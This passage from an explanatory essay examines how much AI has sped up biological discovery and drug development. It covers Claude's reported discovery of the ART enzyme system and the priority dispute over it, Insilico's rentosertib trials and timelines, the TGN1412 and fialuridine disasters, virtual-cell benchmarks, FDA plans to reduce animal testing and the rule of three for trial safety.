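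The company named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and that the company claims only that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and a neighbouring protein as parts of a larger system.

Human scientists did all the laboratory work. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, they first looked at data another team had published in 2022 on the RNA produced during a viral infection. The data showed that the repeats produced many small RNA molecules. The scientists then put the repeats into *E. coli* and found small RNAs there too. They have not shown that the enzyme copies RNA into DNA, or what the system does for the virus. The work has not been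 peer reviewed.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his group had already found the same system. He says he first noticed the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which cites an account in The New York Times, he also says the group used the same 2022 data. The group had not published any of this work, but Mestre had used Claude for years and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes.

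He does not accuse the company of taking his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he offers two explanations. Information about his work may somehow have entered Claude's training data, or the company's scientists may have brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than "autonomous discovery" suggests. He now thinks the second is more plausible. According to The Insider, the company replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

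Both sides could be telling the truth. Research groups often make the same discovery independently, especially when they search the same public data. An outsider can't check what Claude learned in training, but another laboratory could partly test the second explanation by giving the same instruction to a model that finished training before Mestre uploaded anything, and seeing whether it picks out the repeats. Success would show that a model can find them without his drafts, but failure would be harder to interpret because the older model would also be less capable.

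If the company's account is correct, an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for such a search. If that means four weeks to three months, 21 hours is about 30 to 100 times faster, close to the ceiling that Hebenstreit and colleagues assumed for cognitive work. The comparison is the company's own estimate, but the search involved reading far more DNA than a person could, and it supports the claim that AI can speed up this part of biology enormously. If Mestre's account is correct, people had found the system before AI searched for it, though he also spent part of his four years studying it, so they can't be compared directly with the 21 hours.

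It is less clear how much human judgement went into the search. Scripps News quotes Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, who considers it a real change that an AI receives a broad instruction and decides for itself what is interesting. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. They chose a family of enzymes that was likely to contain something useful, and making that kind of choice is part of being a good biologist.

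The search was also only the first step. Biologists were at a similar point with CRISPR by about 2002, when they knew that some of the repeats produced small RNAs but not what the repeats were for. The gene-editing tool came ten years later. ART may become a tool much sooner, because biologists now have better methods and know what to look for, or it may never become one. Anthropic itself notes in *Claude accelerates protein design* that most recent discoveries by AI have come in areas where people can check the results relatively quickly, such as mathematics.

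Mestre is winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other AI models. Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate to give unpublished results to such systems. If they share less, AI will have less access to the newest biological data, which Amodei and McCarty both count among the things it needs most.

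## Rentosertib: a drug designed with AI, from computer to patients

Amodei's forecast requires discoveries to become treatments quickly. The development of rentosertib, an experimental pill, is one of the best-documented attempts to do this with AI. Its developer, Hong Kong-listed Insilico Medicine, used software to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule.

Rentosertib is meant for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason and makes breathing harder. Without treatment, about half of patients die within two or three years. The three approved drugs (nintedanib, pirfenidone and nerandomilast) only slow the disease, according to *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

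### Choosing the protein

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's target-finding software, PandaOmics. PandaOmics combines measurements of gene activity in patients' lung tissue with maps of how proteins affect one another and with the text of papers, trial records and grant applications. Several programs score each gene, and PandaOmics merges the scores into a ranking.

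The company tested the software by training it only on data published before a certain date, then checking whether it picked out the targets that drug companies later took up. This is a sensible test of how well the software predicts the industry's interest, but most targets that interest the industry never lead to a drug.

People also narrowed the search by telling the software to consider only kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, and related receptors. They preferred targets that were new to the disease and that a small molecule could block. Insilico Medicine's *AI-discovered Novel Antifibrotic* adds that the target also had to be important in ageing. With these settings, the software ranked a kinase called TNIK first.

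Ren and colleagues cite earlier work connecting TNIK to several processes that drive scarring, including an experiment in which a TNIK blocker reduced a scarring-related change in human lung cancer cells. Zuojun Xu, the Beijing physician who leads the drug's latest trial, therefore goes too far in saying that TNIK "had never previously been linked to fibrosis". But nobody had studied it as a target for treating this disease. The software seems to have combined existing knowledge in a new way, which is what a cleverer researcher would do, according to *Think Twice*.

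### Designing the molecule

Other scientists had already published the three-dimensional structure of the relevant part of TNIK. A kinase needs ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, and a drug can disable the kinase by occupying the pocket where ATP fits. The researchers chose this pocket and required the molecule to form a hydrogen bond with a particular amino acid at the pocket's edge and to reach into a cavity at the back. Such cavities differ more from one kinase to the next, so a molecule that fills one is less likely to disable the wrong enzyme.

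Thirty generative programs then proposed structures in parallel and shared their scores with one another. The team picked molecules that looked new, easy to make and suitable as drugs, and had them synthesised. The first batches bound TNIK tightly, but liver enzymes broke them down too fast, they hardly dissolved, and they interfered with enzymes that clear other medicines from the body. Further rounds of design and testing produced rentosertib.

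Insilico Medicine says it made and tested fewer than 80 molecules. Conventional programmes often make hundreds or thousands, so the company seems to have needed far fewer experiments, as protein designers have.

The tests on cells and animals took as long as usual. In one cell experiment, the researchers had to wait until the eighth day to measure the result. In another experiment, they gave mice bleomycin, a chemical that scars the lungs, and examined them three weeks later. Two weeks of treatment with the higher doses had reduced the scarred area by more than 75%. This result was encouraging, but a three-week-old chemical injury in a mouse is a rough substitute for a disease that develops over years in elderly people.

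### What the 18 months include

In February 2021 the company announced that it had gone from searching for a target to choosing a preclinical candidate in less than 18 months. A preclinical candidate is a molecule good enough to justify the formal safety studies that regulators require before a first test in people. Kahn (2021), in *Startup says A.I. helped it find treatment for rare lung disease*, wrote that this process often takes more than four years.

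The 18 months include design, chemistry and early tests in cells and animals, but not the formal safety studies, which began at the end of that period, or any tests in people. They also leave out the years the company spent building its software. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports the same criticism of an earlier AI design project, whose widely quoted timeline excluded the time spent developing the model.

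Insilico Medicine says the first volunteer received the drug around nine months later. The company therefore took about 27 months to reach clinical trials, not 18 as Fortune (2026) reported.

The costs are less clear. In 2021 the company put them at about $1.8 million for lung fibrosis and another $0.8 million for related diseases. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, a later review, gives about $150,000, but warns that the time and cost figures come from the industry.

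The speed does not seem to have been a fluke. Insilico Medicine says it has now nominated 31 preclinical candidates, typically in 12 to 18 months each, and that the conventional process takes 2.5 to more than 4 years. An independent comparison would be better evidence, but AI has probably shortened this stage.

### The first 71 patients

Testing in people began in Australia in late 2021, with a dose of a tenth of a milligram. Then 78 healthy volunteers took part in a phase 1 trial in New Zealand. Doctors raised the dose in steps, because animal tests can't guarantee that a dose is safe for people. A second phase 1 trial followed in China. Nearly all the side effects were mild.

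AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the company completed these early trials within 30 months of starting the project, but the dates don't fit. If the project began 18 months before February 2021, the 30 months ended in early 2022, and phase 1 was registered only in December 2021 (*A Phase 1, Evaluate the Safety, Tolerability, and Pharmacokinetics of INS018_055*, 2021). Thirty months is about right for the start of phase 1.

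The first trial in patients, phase 2a, took place at 22 hospitals in China. Doctors randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three rentosertib dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither the doctors nor the patients knew which treatment each patient was getting. About half of the patients also took one of the standard drugs. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* summarises the results, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025.

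| Group | Patients | Patients with any adverse event | Patients with a serious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

An adverse event is any medical problem that appears during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. According to AJMC, the adverse events that most often led patients to stop treatment were liver damage and diarrhoea.

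The most quoted result concerns forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in those who took the placebo. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, from +10.9 to +185.9 ml for the drug and from −116.1 to +75.6 ml for the placebo. (The review that gave the $150,000 figure wrongly describes 98.4 ml as the gain over placebo. It is the change from the patients' own starting values.)

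The gain over placebo was 118.7 ml, with a 95% range of about −10 to +250 ml by a rough calculation from the two intervals. So the drug may work very well, but the trial doesn't quite rule out that it does nothing, especially since 60 mg once a day had the best result of three schedules. The groups were also small enough for a single patient to matter a lot. One placebo patient's readings differed by more than 600 ml between the screening visit and the start of treatment, and a 600 ml error in one patient shifts the average of a group of 17 by 35 ml.

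The same caution applies to the side effects. There were seven serious cases among 18 patients and three among 17, but if the drug made no difference, a split at least this unfavourable would still turn up about 15% of the time. Insilico Medicine calls the safety profile manageable, and that may be true, but 18 patients are too few to show it. The company's protocol made the share of patients with an adverse event the primary endpoint, the outcome on which a trial is mainly judged, and lung capacity a secondary one.

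A 12-week result in this disease is weak evidence about a year of treatment, because other drugs have looked promising at 12 weeks and then did badly in later trials. In FLORA, a 2018 trial with 23 patients, lung capacity rose by 8 ml on the drug ziritaxestat and fell by 87 ml on placebo. The drug then failed in two large trials. In one of them, 9.3% of patients on the higher dose died, compared with 4.7% on placebo, HCPLive reports. Another drug, bexotegrast, slowed the loss of lung capacity in its phase 2 trial, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Its developer stopped the next trial in March 2025 because more patients on the drug had adverse events related to their lung disease, Clinical Trials Arena reports. People chose the targets of both drugs without Insilico's software, and TNIK may turn out to be a better target.

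### When could doctors prescribe it?

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September 2026 that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. This time the primary endpoint is the yearly decline in lung capacity. With nine times as many patients as in the comparison above, the uncertainty should shrink to about a third, or roughly 40 ml either way, if half of the patients get the drug and their results vary about as much as before. The trial would very likely detect an effect as large as that of nintedanib, which reduced the yearly loss from about 240 to 115 ml in one of two trials by Luca Richeldi and colleagues (2014).

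Xu expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 "under favorable conditions", which means late 2029 at the earliest. Even that looks tight. In phase 2a, 22 hospitals took nine months to enrol 71 patients. At the same rate per hospital, 47 centres would need about 19 months to enrol 320. The last patient would then finish in the spring of 2029, leaving about five months for the analysis and the regulator's review. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that China has given the drug a breakthrough designation, which could speed up the review. If the drug works, approval still seems more likely in 2030 than in 2029.

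Approval in the United States would presumably take longer. A parallel phase 2a trial began there in February 2024 with a target of 60 patients, according to *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2023). PlainTrial lists it as still recruiting, with the target reduced to 40, and FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT05975983* showed no results in March 2026. In China, the company finished enrolling patients in a larger trial of the same drug, with the same length of treatment, in nine months.

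### How much time did AI save?

Each stage in the table is timed from its start to the start of the next. For the conventional drug, the first row uses the three to six years given in *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review. The other rows use averages for 2011 to 2020 from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry association. These averages cover all kinds of disease, so the comparison is only approximate.

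| Stage | Rentosertib | Conventional drug |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a target to first human dose | 27 months | 36 to 72 months |
| First human dose to first phase 2 patient | 19 months | 28 months |
| First phase 2 patient to first phase 3 patient | 39 months | 43 months |
| First phase 3 patient to approval | 36 to 48 months (forecast) | 55 months |
| Total | 121 to 133 months | 162 to 198 months |

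Rentosertib would therefore take at least ten years from the first search to approval, versus about 13.5 to 16.5 years for a conventional drug. Up to about four years of that saving comes before the first human dose, the stage where AI was used most.

If design had taken no time, the whole project would take 103 months instead of 121, a speed-up of 1.17 times, and approval would come in March 2028 instead of September 2029. This overstates the possible saving, because the 18 months counted as design also included tests in cells and mice. Eighteen months is a long time for patients with this disease, but a perfect drug designer could save no more than that on this project unless it also designed a drug that needed less testing.

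However, much of the remaining 103 months isn't fixed by biology. For example, 39 months passed between the first patient in phase 2a and the first in phase 3, though each phase 2a patient took the drug for only 12 weeks. The last one finished in August 2024, 25 months before phase 3 began. In that time the company had to analyse the data, plan a larger trial and prepare 47 centres, and it also listed its shares on the stock exchange. Starting phase 3 six months after phase 2a ended would have saved 19 months, slightly more than designing the drug instantly.

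An AGI might shorten this kind of delay a lot. It could draft the trial documents, analyse results the day they arrive and find suitable patients in hospital records, if hospitals and regulators let it. The two trials in patients involve only 64 weeks of treatment in total. The ceiling of 1.17 applies to better drug design, and an AI that also ran the trials better could do considerably more.

In the phase 2a trial, blood levels of a collagen-related protein tended to fall in patients whose lung capacity rose. This is only a correlation in a small trial, but if larger trials confirm the link, doctors might use the protein to tell earlier who is benefiting, which could make later trials shorter.

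A faster design stage also does little to shorten the later stages. Insilico Medicine nominated nine new candidates in the first eight months of 2026, while its most advanced drug was just entering phase 3. Even a new form of the same drug has to go back to an early stage. *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (Insilico Medicine, 2026) describes an inhaled version that has permission to start a phase 1 trial with about 80 people.

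### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

Speed matters less if the drug fails, as most do. By the industry association's averages, 52% of drugs pass phase 1, 29% pass phase 2, 58% pass phase 3, and 91% of those that pass phase 3 win approval. Together, these rates mean that about 8% of drugs that enter trials, or one in 13, win approval.

The best-known count of trial results for AI-discovered drugs is *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues. They looked at companies built around AI and defined "AI-discovered" broadly, covering molecules and vaccines that AI designed, drugs against targets that AI found, and old drugs for which AI found a new use. Of the 24 such drugs that had completed phase 1, 21 (88%) succeeded. Of the 10 that had completed phase 2, 4 succeeded.

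With samples this small, the 95% range is about 68% to 97% for phase 1 and 12% to 74% for phase 2. So the phase 1 rate seems better than the usual 52%, but the phase 2 rate could be much better or much worse than average. According to AJMC, Insilico's own scientists acknowledge that AI-discovered drugs have failed in phase 2 about as often as others.

This pattern makes sense because success in phase 1 depends mostly on the molecule. Software can learn from large datasets on earlier drugs which molecules people tolerate and which stay in the body long enough. Success in phase 2 depends more on the choice of target, for which there is much less data. But part of the phase 1 advantage may come from the choice of projects, because a company has an easier start if it works on a target whose safety others have already tested.

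If AI raised phase 1 success to 88% and changed nothing else, the industry would need about 8 drugs in trials for each approval instead of 13. If AI instead doubled phase 2 success to 58%, the industry would need about 6 and would avoid many expensive failures in patients. Choosing better targets could therefore be worth more than designing molecules faster, but AI's record so far is weakest in choosing targets.

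Several of the failures listed in *AI in Drug Discovery* fit this account. Exscientia stopped one programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type had little effect. Recursion, another company built around AI, had used automated microscope images of cells to identify an existing compound, REC-994, as a possible treatment for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. In a 12-month phase 2 trial, the compound appeared safe and brain scans showed signs of a benefit. Those signs disappeared with longer follow-up, and Recursion dropped the compound in May 2025.

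The biggest success was zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Nimbus and Schrödinger designed it with physics-based simulations and machine learning, and Takeda later bought it. In December 2025 Takeda reported that it beat both a placebo and an existing pill in two phase 3 trials. Biologists already had good evidence that its target, the protein TYK2, mattered in psoriasis, and a less selective drug against the same protein was on the market. The software was used to design a better molecule, the task at which AI has done best.

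Whether regulators have approved an AI-discovered drug depends on what counts as AI-discovered. Insilico Medicine describes its phase 3 trial as the world's first for a drug developed with generative AI, and if that is correct, no such drug can have completed the usual route to approval. If the definition includes existing drugs that AI helped match to a new disease, regulators have approved at least one. In February 2020 researchers at BenevolentAI used AI to search existing medicines for a possible COVID-19 treatment and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill. American regulators authorised it for emergency use that November and fully approved it for hospitalised adults in 2022. It took only nine months to reach patients because doctors already knew the right doses and the main side effects from years of treating arthritis.

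## Can simulation replace the first test in people? The TGN1412 trial and today's cell models

Unlike baricitinib, which doctors knew from years of use, the antibody TGN1412 had never been given to a person until a trial team in London infused it into six healthy men on 13 March 2006. TGN1412 targeted CD28, a molecule on the surface of T cells, which direct much of the body's immune response. The German company TeGenero had developed the antibody to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases, in which the immune system attacks the patient's own tissues.

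The men received 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight. According to the review *TGN1412*, monkeys had received 5 to 50 mg per kilogram without obvious serious harm, which is 50 to 500 times the men's dose. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that all six men were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours. Their T cells had set off a cytokine storm, a flood of the signalling proteins that immune cells use to activate one another. All six survived, but *Living in LALA land* notes that some have permanent injuries.

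### What the animals lacked

A T cell normally needs two signals before it responds, one from a specific threat and one through CD28. TGN1412 stimulated CD28 so strongly that the first signal hardly mattered. In rodents, similar antibodies mainly increased the number of regulatory T cells, which suppress other T cells, and the developers expected the same in people.

Monkeys looked like a good test because the antibody's target, CD28, seemed to be the same in monkeys and humans. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* compared the CD28 of 25 monkeys with the human version and found the outer part identical. The antibody also bound monkey and human T cells about equally well, but the monkey cells didn't show the rise in calcium that accompanies activation.

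The likely reason involves effector memory T cells, which remain after past infections and react quickly. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* explains that macaques' helper T cells lose CD28 as they become effector memory cells, while human ones keep it. TGN1412 therefore had no target on the monkeys' version of the cells that made the men ill. Laboratory mice live in such clean cages that they develop hardly any of these cells, and their regulatory T cells also protect them. When Gogishvili, Langenhorst and colleagues (2009) removed the regulatory cells before giving mice a similar antibody, the mice released inflammatory cytokines too (*Rapid Regulatory T-Cell Response Prevents Cytokine Storm in CD28 Superagonist Treated Mice*).

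Richard Stebbings and colleagues reproduced the reaction in 2007 with human blood cells. Simply adding TGN1412 to the cells did almost nothing. When they first dried the antibody onto plastic, so that it stayed in place as the cells touched it, the T cells multiplied and released cytokines. A test on human cells could therefore also have missed the danger if researchers had set it up in the obvious way.

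*Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* reports that nobody knew in 2006 that macaques' memory cells lack CD28, so an AGI could not have found this in the literature. It would still have had good reasons to suspect a reaction, because immunologists already knew that molecules of this kind could trigger cytokine release, and the developers had selected TGN1412 for its strength. A cleverer researcher might have tested the antibody on human cells in several arrangements, which takes days and requires no simulation. It would also have helped to infuse one man and wait until the next day before treating the second.

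Researchers later gave the antibody, renamed TAB08, to a new group of healthy volunteers. They used an improved test on human cells to help choose the dose, started at a thousandth of the London dose, and saw no cytokine storm. Better laboratory tests made the new trial much safer, but researchers still had to test the antibody in people.

### Harm that appeared after two months

Fialuridine, a drug against the hepatitis B virus, caused a slower disaster in 1993. Peltz and Glenn's *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* describes a trial in which 15 patients were supposed to take the drug for six months. For the first eight weeks, virus levels fell and patients had few side effects. By week 13 the doctors had stopped the trial. Seven patients developed liver failure. Five of them died, and the other two survived with transplants.

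Before the fatal trial, mice, rats, dogs and monkeys given up to 1,000 times the human dose had shown no liver damage, according to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*. *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* reports that four earlier trials in people had also found no toxicity, but those trials were shorter. Even in the fatal trial, five patients who took the drug for less than four weeks showed no sign of harm.

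Fialuridine damages mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. Human mitochondria, unlike those of mice, seem to have a transporter that lets the drug in. A cell can run for some time on the mitochondria it already has, which helps explain the delay.

A model would have needed three kinds of data to predict this: which transporters human mitochondria have, how much of the drug builds up over weeks, and how much damage a liver can take before it fails. Later tests supplied some of this data. In one long-lasting culture, about 5 micromoles per litre was enough to poison human liver cells, while rat cells withstood more than 100. Peltz and Glenn gave fialuridine to mice whose livers contained human cells, and the mice developed liver failure. But these tests came after the deaths, which had shown scientists what to look for. An AGI in 1993 could have asked for experiments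 on human liver cells, but it would first have had to find a way to keep such cells alive and working for weeks.

### What a simulated patient would have to contain

To predict the London reaction, a simulation would have to include how much CD28 each type of immune cell carries, how a cell responds when the antibody pulls on its CD28, which cytokines the cell then releases, and how those cytokines affect other cells and organs. To predict fialuridine's toxicity, it would also have to follow the chemistry inside mitochondria over months. Either simulation would have to represent many different people, because a dose that is harmless to one person can injure another.

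Anything a simulation leaves out could make its prediction wrong. A perfect simulation of a monkey would have predicted that TGN1412 was safe, and checking it against more monkeys would have made everyone more confident in that prediction. Only data from human cells or people could have revealed the mistake.

*Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* simulates part of this process with equations that describe how cytokines raise and lower one another's levels. But the equations rely on blood measurements from the six London volunteers, so the model could not have protected them, though it might help protect other people.

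### Virtual cells and simple guesses

Most current simulation work has the more modest aim of predicting how one cell responds to one change. The programs, called virtual cells, are trained on many experiments in which researchers switch a gene on or off, or add a drug, and then measure which other genes become more or less active. The trained model has to predict the results of new experiments. A good model would let biologists try thousands of changes on a computer and test only the most promising in a dish.

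In the best-known test, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared seven AI models with deliberately crude guesses (*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, *Nature Methods*, 2025). One comparison used data from human leukaemia cells in which other researchers had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the data for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half.

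One crude guess was that nothing would change. Another, the additive guess, was that the two genes' separate effects would combine. If activating gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and activating gene B triples it, the additive guess for activating both is a sixfold rise. All seven models had larger errors than the additive guess.

The additive guess can't predict surprises, where a pair of genes has an effect that the single genes would not suggest, so an AI model should be useful there. About 4% of the measured effects were surprises, and none of the models detected them better than the guess that nothing changes. For single genes the models had not seen before, none consistently predicted the effects better than the average of the training data.

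The comparison was fair in important ways, since the team asked the models' developers to check its code and acknowledged that it had used only four datasets, all from cancer cells. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from the drug company Pfizer, also found a simple method that beat the best AI models. Another study, *Systema*, found that simple averages were about as good as three established models across ten datasets.

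### Was the test itself at fault?

The main reply, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, attributes the earlier results largely to the way researchers score predictions. This is a reasonable complaint, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a drug changes 50 genes out of 10,000 by two units each and leaves the rest alone. A guess of "no change" is wrong by two units on each of those 50 genes, so its total squared error is 50 × 4 = 200. A model that gets all 50 exactly right but is wrong by 0.2 units on each of the other 9,950 has an error of 9,950 × 0.04 = 398. The guess of "no change" scores better, although only the model shows which genes the drug affects. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that this kind of scoring also harms training, because a model can lower its error by predicting something close to the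 average every time. It proposes giving more weight to the genes that change.

Better scoring doesn't always favour the models, however. According to slides from an industry workshop at EMBL (2025), a European laboratory where two of the *Nature Methods* authors had worked, one popular score is too generous. Many different changes disturb a cell in much the same way, so a model that has learned only this common reaction scores as if it could predict the effect of each change.

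Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid these problems in *VCBench* by using several scores to test six predictors and three simple baselines. In one comparison, on blood cells from donors the models had not seen, every prediction had a correlation above 0.9 with the real overall change, but the models identified only about a third of the 50 most affected genes.

The results for new drugs are more worrying for safety testing. Two models correctly predicted whether affected genes would become more or less active about 81% of the time, but the changes they predicted were less than a third of the real size. Another model got the size roughly right but the direction right only 49% of the time, no better than chance. A toxicologist who trusted the first two models could easily mistake a severe reaction for a mild one.

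Public contests have produced similar results, with some progress. In 2025 more than 1,200 teams took part in a contest run by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, to predict what happens when 300 different genes are turned down in human stem cells. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models did not consistently beat naive baselines, and that almost all of them did worse on the average error per gene. The models had improved at telling one change from another and at finding the affected genes. The winners combined AI with ordinary statistics, and the company Turbine placed near the top with a regression model, a much simpler method. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* says that with relevant data some predictions can approach the consistency of repeated laboratory experiments.

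The next contest was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes six types of cell whose reactions the teams had never seen. The teams received only measurements of the undisturbed cells and a list of genes. This is closer to what doctors need, since many cells in the body don't survive in a dish or are too rare to experiment on. Illumina (2026), which makes DNA-sequencing machines, announced in November that it had won. Its entry drew on its own experiments in more than 200 types of cell. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the top seven teams all relied on real experiments.

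Google DeepMind released a new cell model in December 2026. Its *CellGemma* claims that the model captures nearly 50% more biological signal than a simple average. MeteoWeb's *CellGemma di Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that CellGemma captured 49% of the obtainable signal, compared with 33% for the average and 31% for the best earlier model of the same breadth. CellGemma therefore still misses about half of what a model could in principle predict. These figures come from the developer, but if other laboratories confirm them, it will no longer be true that AI can't beat a crude guess. The company and its academic partners also used the model to find drugs that made resistant tumour cells vulnerable to an immune therapy in the laboratory, so a model can be useful for choosing experiments long before anyone could trust it to replace them.

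### More thinking, or more measurements?

In the *Nature Methods* comparison, the most accurate method was a simple linear model that had learned from the same kind of experiment in another type of cell. Training on huge collections of undisturbed cells added very little. This suggests that the models mostly need more data on how cells respond when disturbed, which an AGI could not produce by thinking.

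Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, said in April that a predictive model of the cell needs "orders of magnitude more data". By October it and its partners had put together $1.8 billion in funding, data and equipment to help collect more, according to Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026). Data quality is also a problem. The company Cellular Intelligence reports that many current methods capture fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell, and that larger datasets may not make up for this.

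Much of this work can run in parallel, so an AGI with enough robots could greatly speed it up. Laboratories can disturb a million cells in the same week, but they can't run six-month experiments on human livers that way. Simulating one cell also would not have predicted the London reaction unless the simulation included the other cells it was signalling to. GenBio AI has built a more ambitious simulation, from DNA up to the behaviour of a whole cell. It covers two types of cancer cell so far, and co-founder David Baker, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, says they haven't solved cell biology.

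### Replacing the animals

The case for dropping animal tests, which includes the TGN1412 trial, is much stronger than the case for dropping human ones. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, which uses the London trial as an example of what tests in monkeys can miss. The plan covers safety tests done before a drug reaches people, starting with antibodies, and is meant to extend to other drugs later. The agency wants animal studies to be "the exception rather than the norm" within three to five years.

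As an early step, the FDA would shorten the usual six-month monkey study to three months if an antibody causes no worrying effects in a one-month study and in tests without animals. A typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys at up to $50,000 each, or as much as $7.2 million. That is about 1% of the $650 million to $750 million that the FDA quotes for developing an antibody. If development takes nine years and all other work has to wait for the monkey study, saving three months makes the project only 1.03 times faster. The benefits to the animals, and to patients if the new tests predict better, are stronger reasons for the change.

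The replacements include organ chips, small devices in which human cells grow while liquid flows past them, as blood would. In one study, a liver chip correctly identified 87% of the drugs that had injured patients' livers. That is impressive, since most of these drugs had passed animal tests, but about one harmful drug in eight still looked safe. Testing on a chip is also a physical experiment with living cells, so it shortens the wait for results but doesn't eliminate it.

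The FDA supports its case with the figure that over 90% of drugs that seem safe and effective in animals never win approval. It is fair to criticize animal tests for predicting human results poorly, especially whether a drug will work. But the figure leaves out the drugs that animal tests stopped, so we can't use it to estimate how many dangerous drugs those tests kept from volunteers.

New tests can also perform poorly. The plan lists whole-blood tests among those that can now identify an antibody like TGN1412, but the title of the study it cites, by Sandrine Vessillier and colleagues (2015), calls such tests "poorly predictive" of the reaction TGN1412 caused. Other arrangements of human cells do better, so the idea of testing on human cells is sound, but regulators need to know exactly which test they are accepting.

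Later in 2025 the FDA followed the plan with draft guidance on reducing monkey studies for certain antibodies. Both documents change what happens before the first human dose, but neither proposes skipping that dose. The plan also says the agency should follow the pilot drugs through their clinical trials to make sure the new methods have not made patients less safe.

Simulation can replace part of a trial's control group. A program trained on records of earlier patients predicts how each participant would have done on a placebo, and statisticians compare the prediction with the real outcome. If the correlation between the two is 0.6, the predictions account for 36% of the differences between patients (0.6 squared), and a trial that would have needed 1,000 people could use about 640. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind from the company Unlearn for some later-stage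 trials. The method works because doctors have records of thousands of patients who took a placebo or standard treatment. They have no such records for a new drug, so the program can predict little about its side effects.

### The rule of three

If n people take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, we can be 95% confident that the true risk of that harm is below a limit that, for large trials, is very close to 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows from the fact that if the risk is p, the chance that all n people escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n.

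| People who took the drug without harm | Highest risk the trial leaves plausible |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

(For the two smallest groups the table gives the exact figure, because the rule is too rough there.)

Ruling out a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people therefore takes about 30,000 people. A trial with 10,000 people would have a 37% chance of missing such a harm. If half of the 320 patients in rentosertib's phase 3 trial get the drug and none of them suffers a particular harm, its risk could still be nearly 1 in 50. If the harm also happens to people who don't take the drug, as heart attacks do, researchers need a control group and usually far more people. Drug companies rarely test 30,000 people before approval, so doctors mostly discover rare side effects afterwards, when many patients are already taking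 the medicine.

TGN1412 and fialuridine, however, caused common harms, with TGN1412 injuring six people out of six and fialuridine seven out of fifteen. A trial with a single volunteer would have been enough to reveal the harm from TGN1412. A fialuridine trial might have shown nothing even with 30,000 people if each had taken the drug for only two weeks, because the rule covers only harms that appear while participants are being monitored. A good model of human biology has the best chance of predicting common harms like these, since they don't depend on an unusual patient.

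### When a trusted model could lower the number

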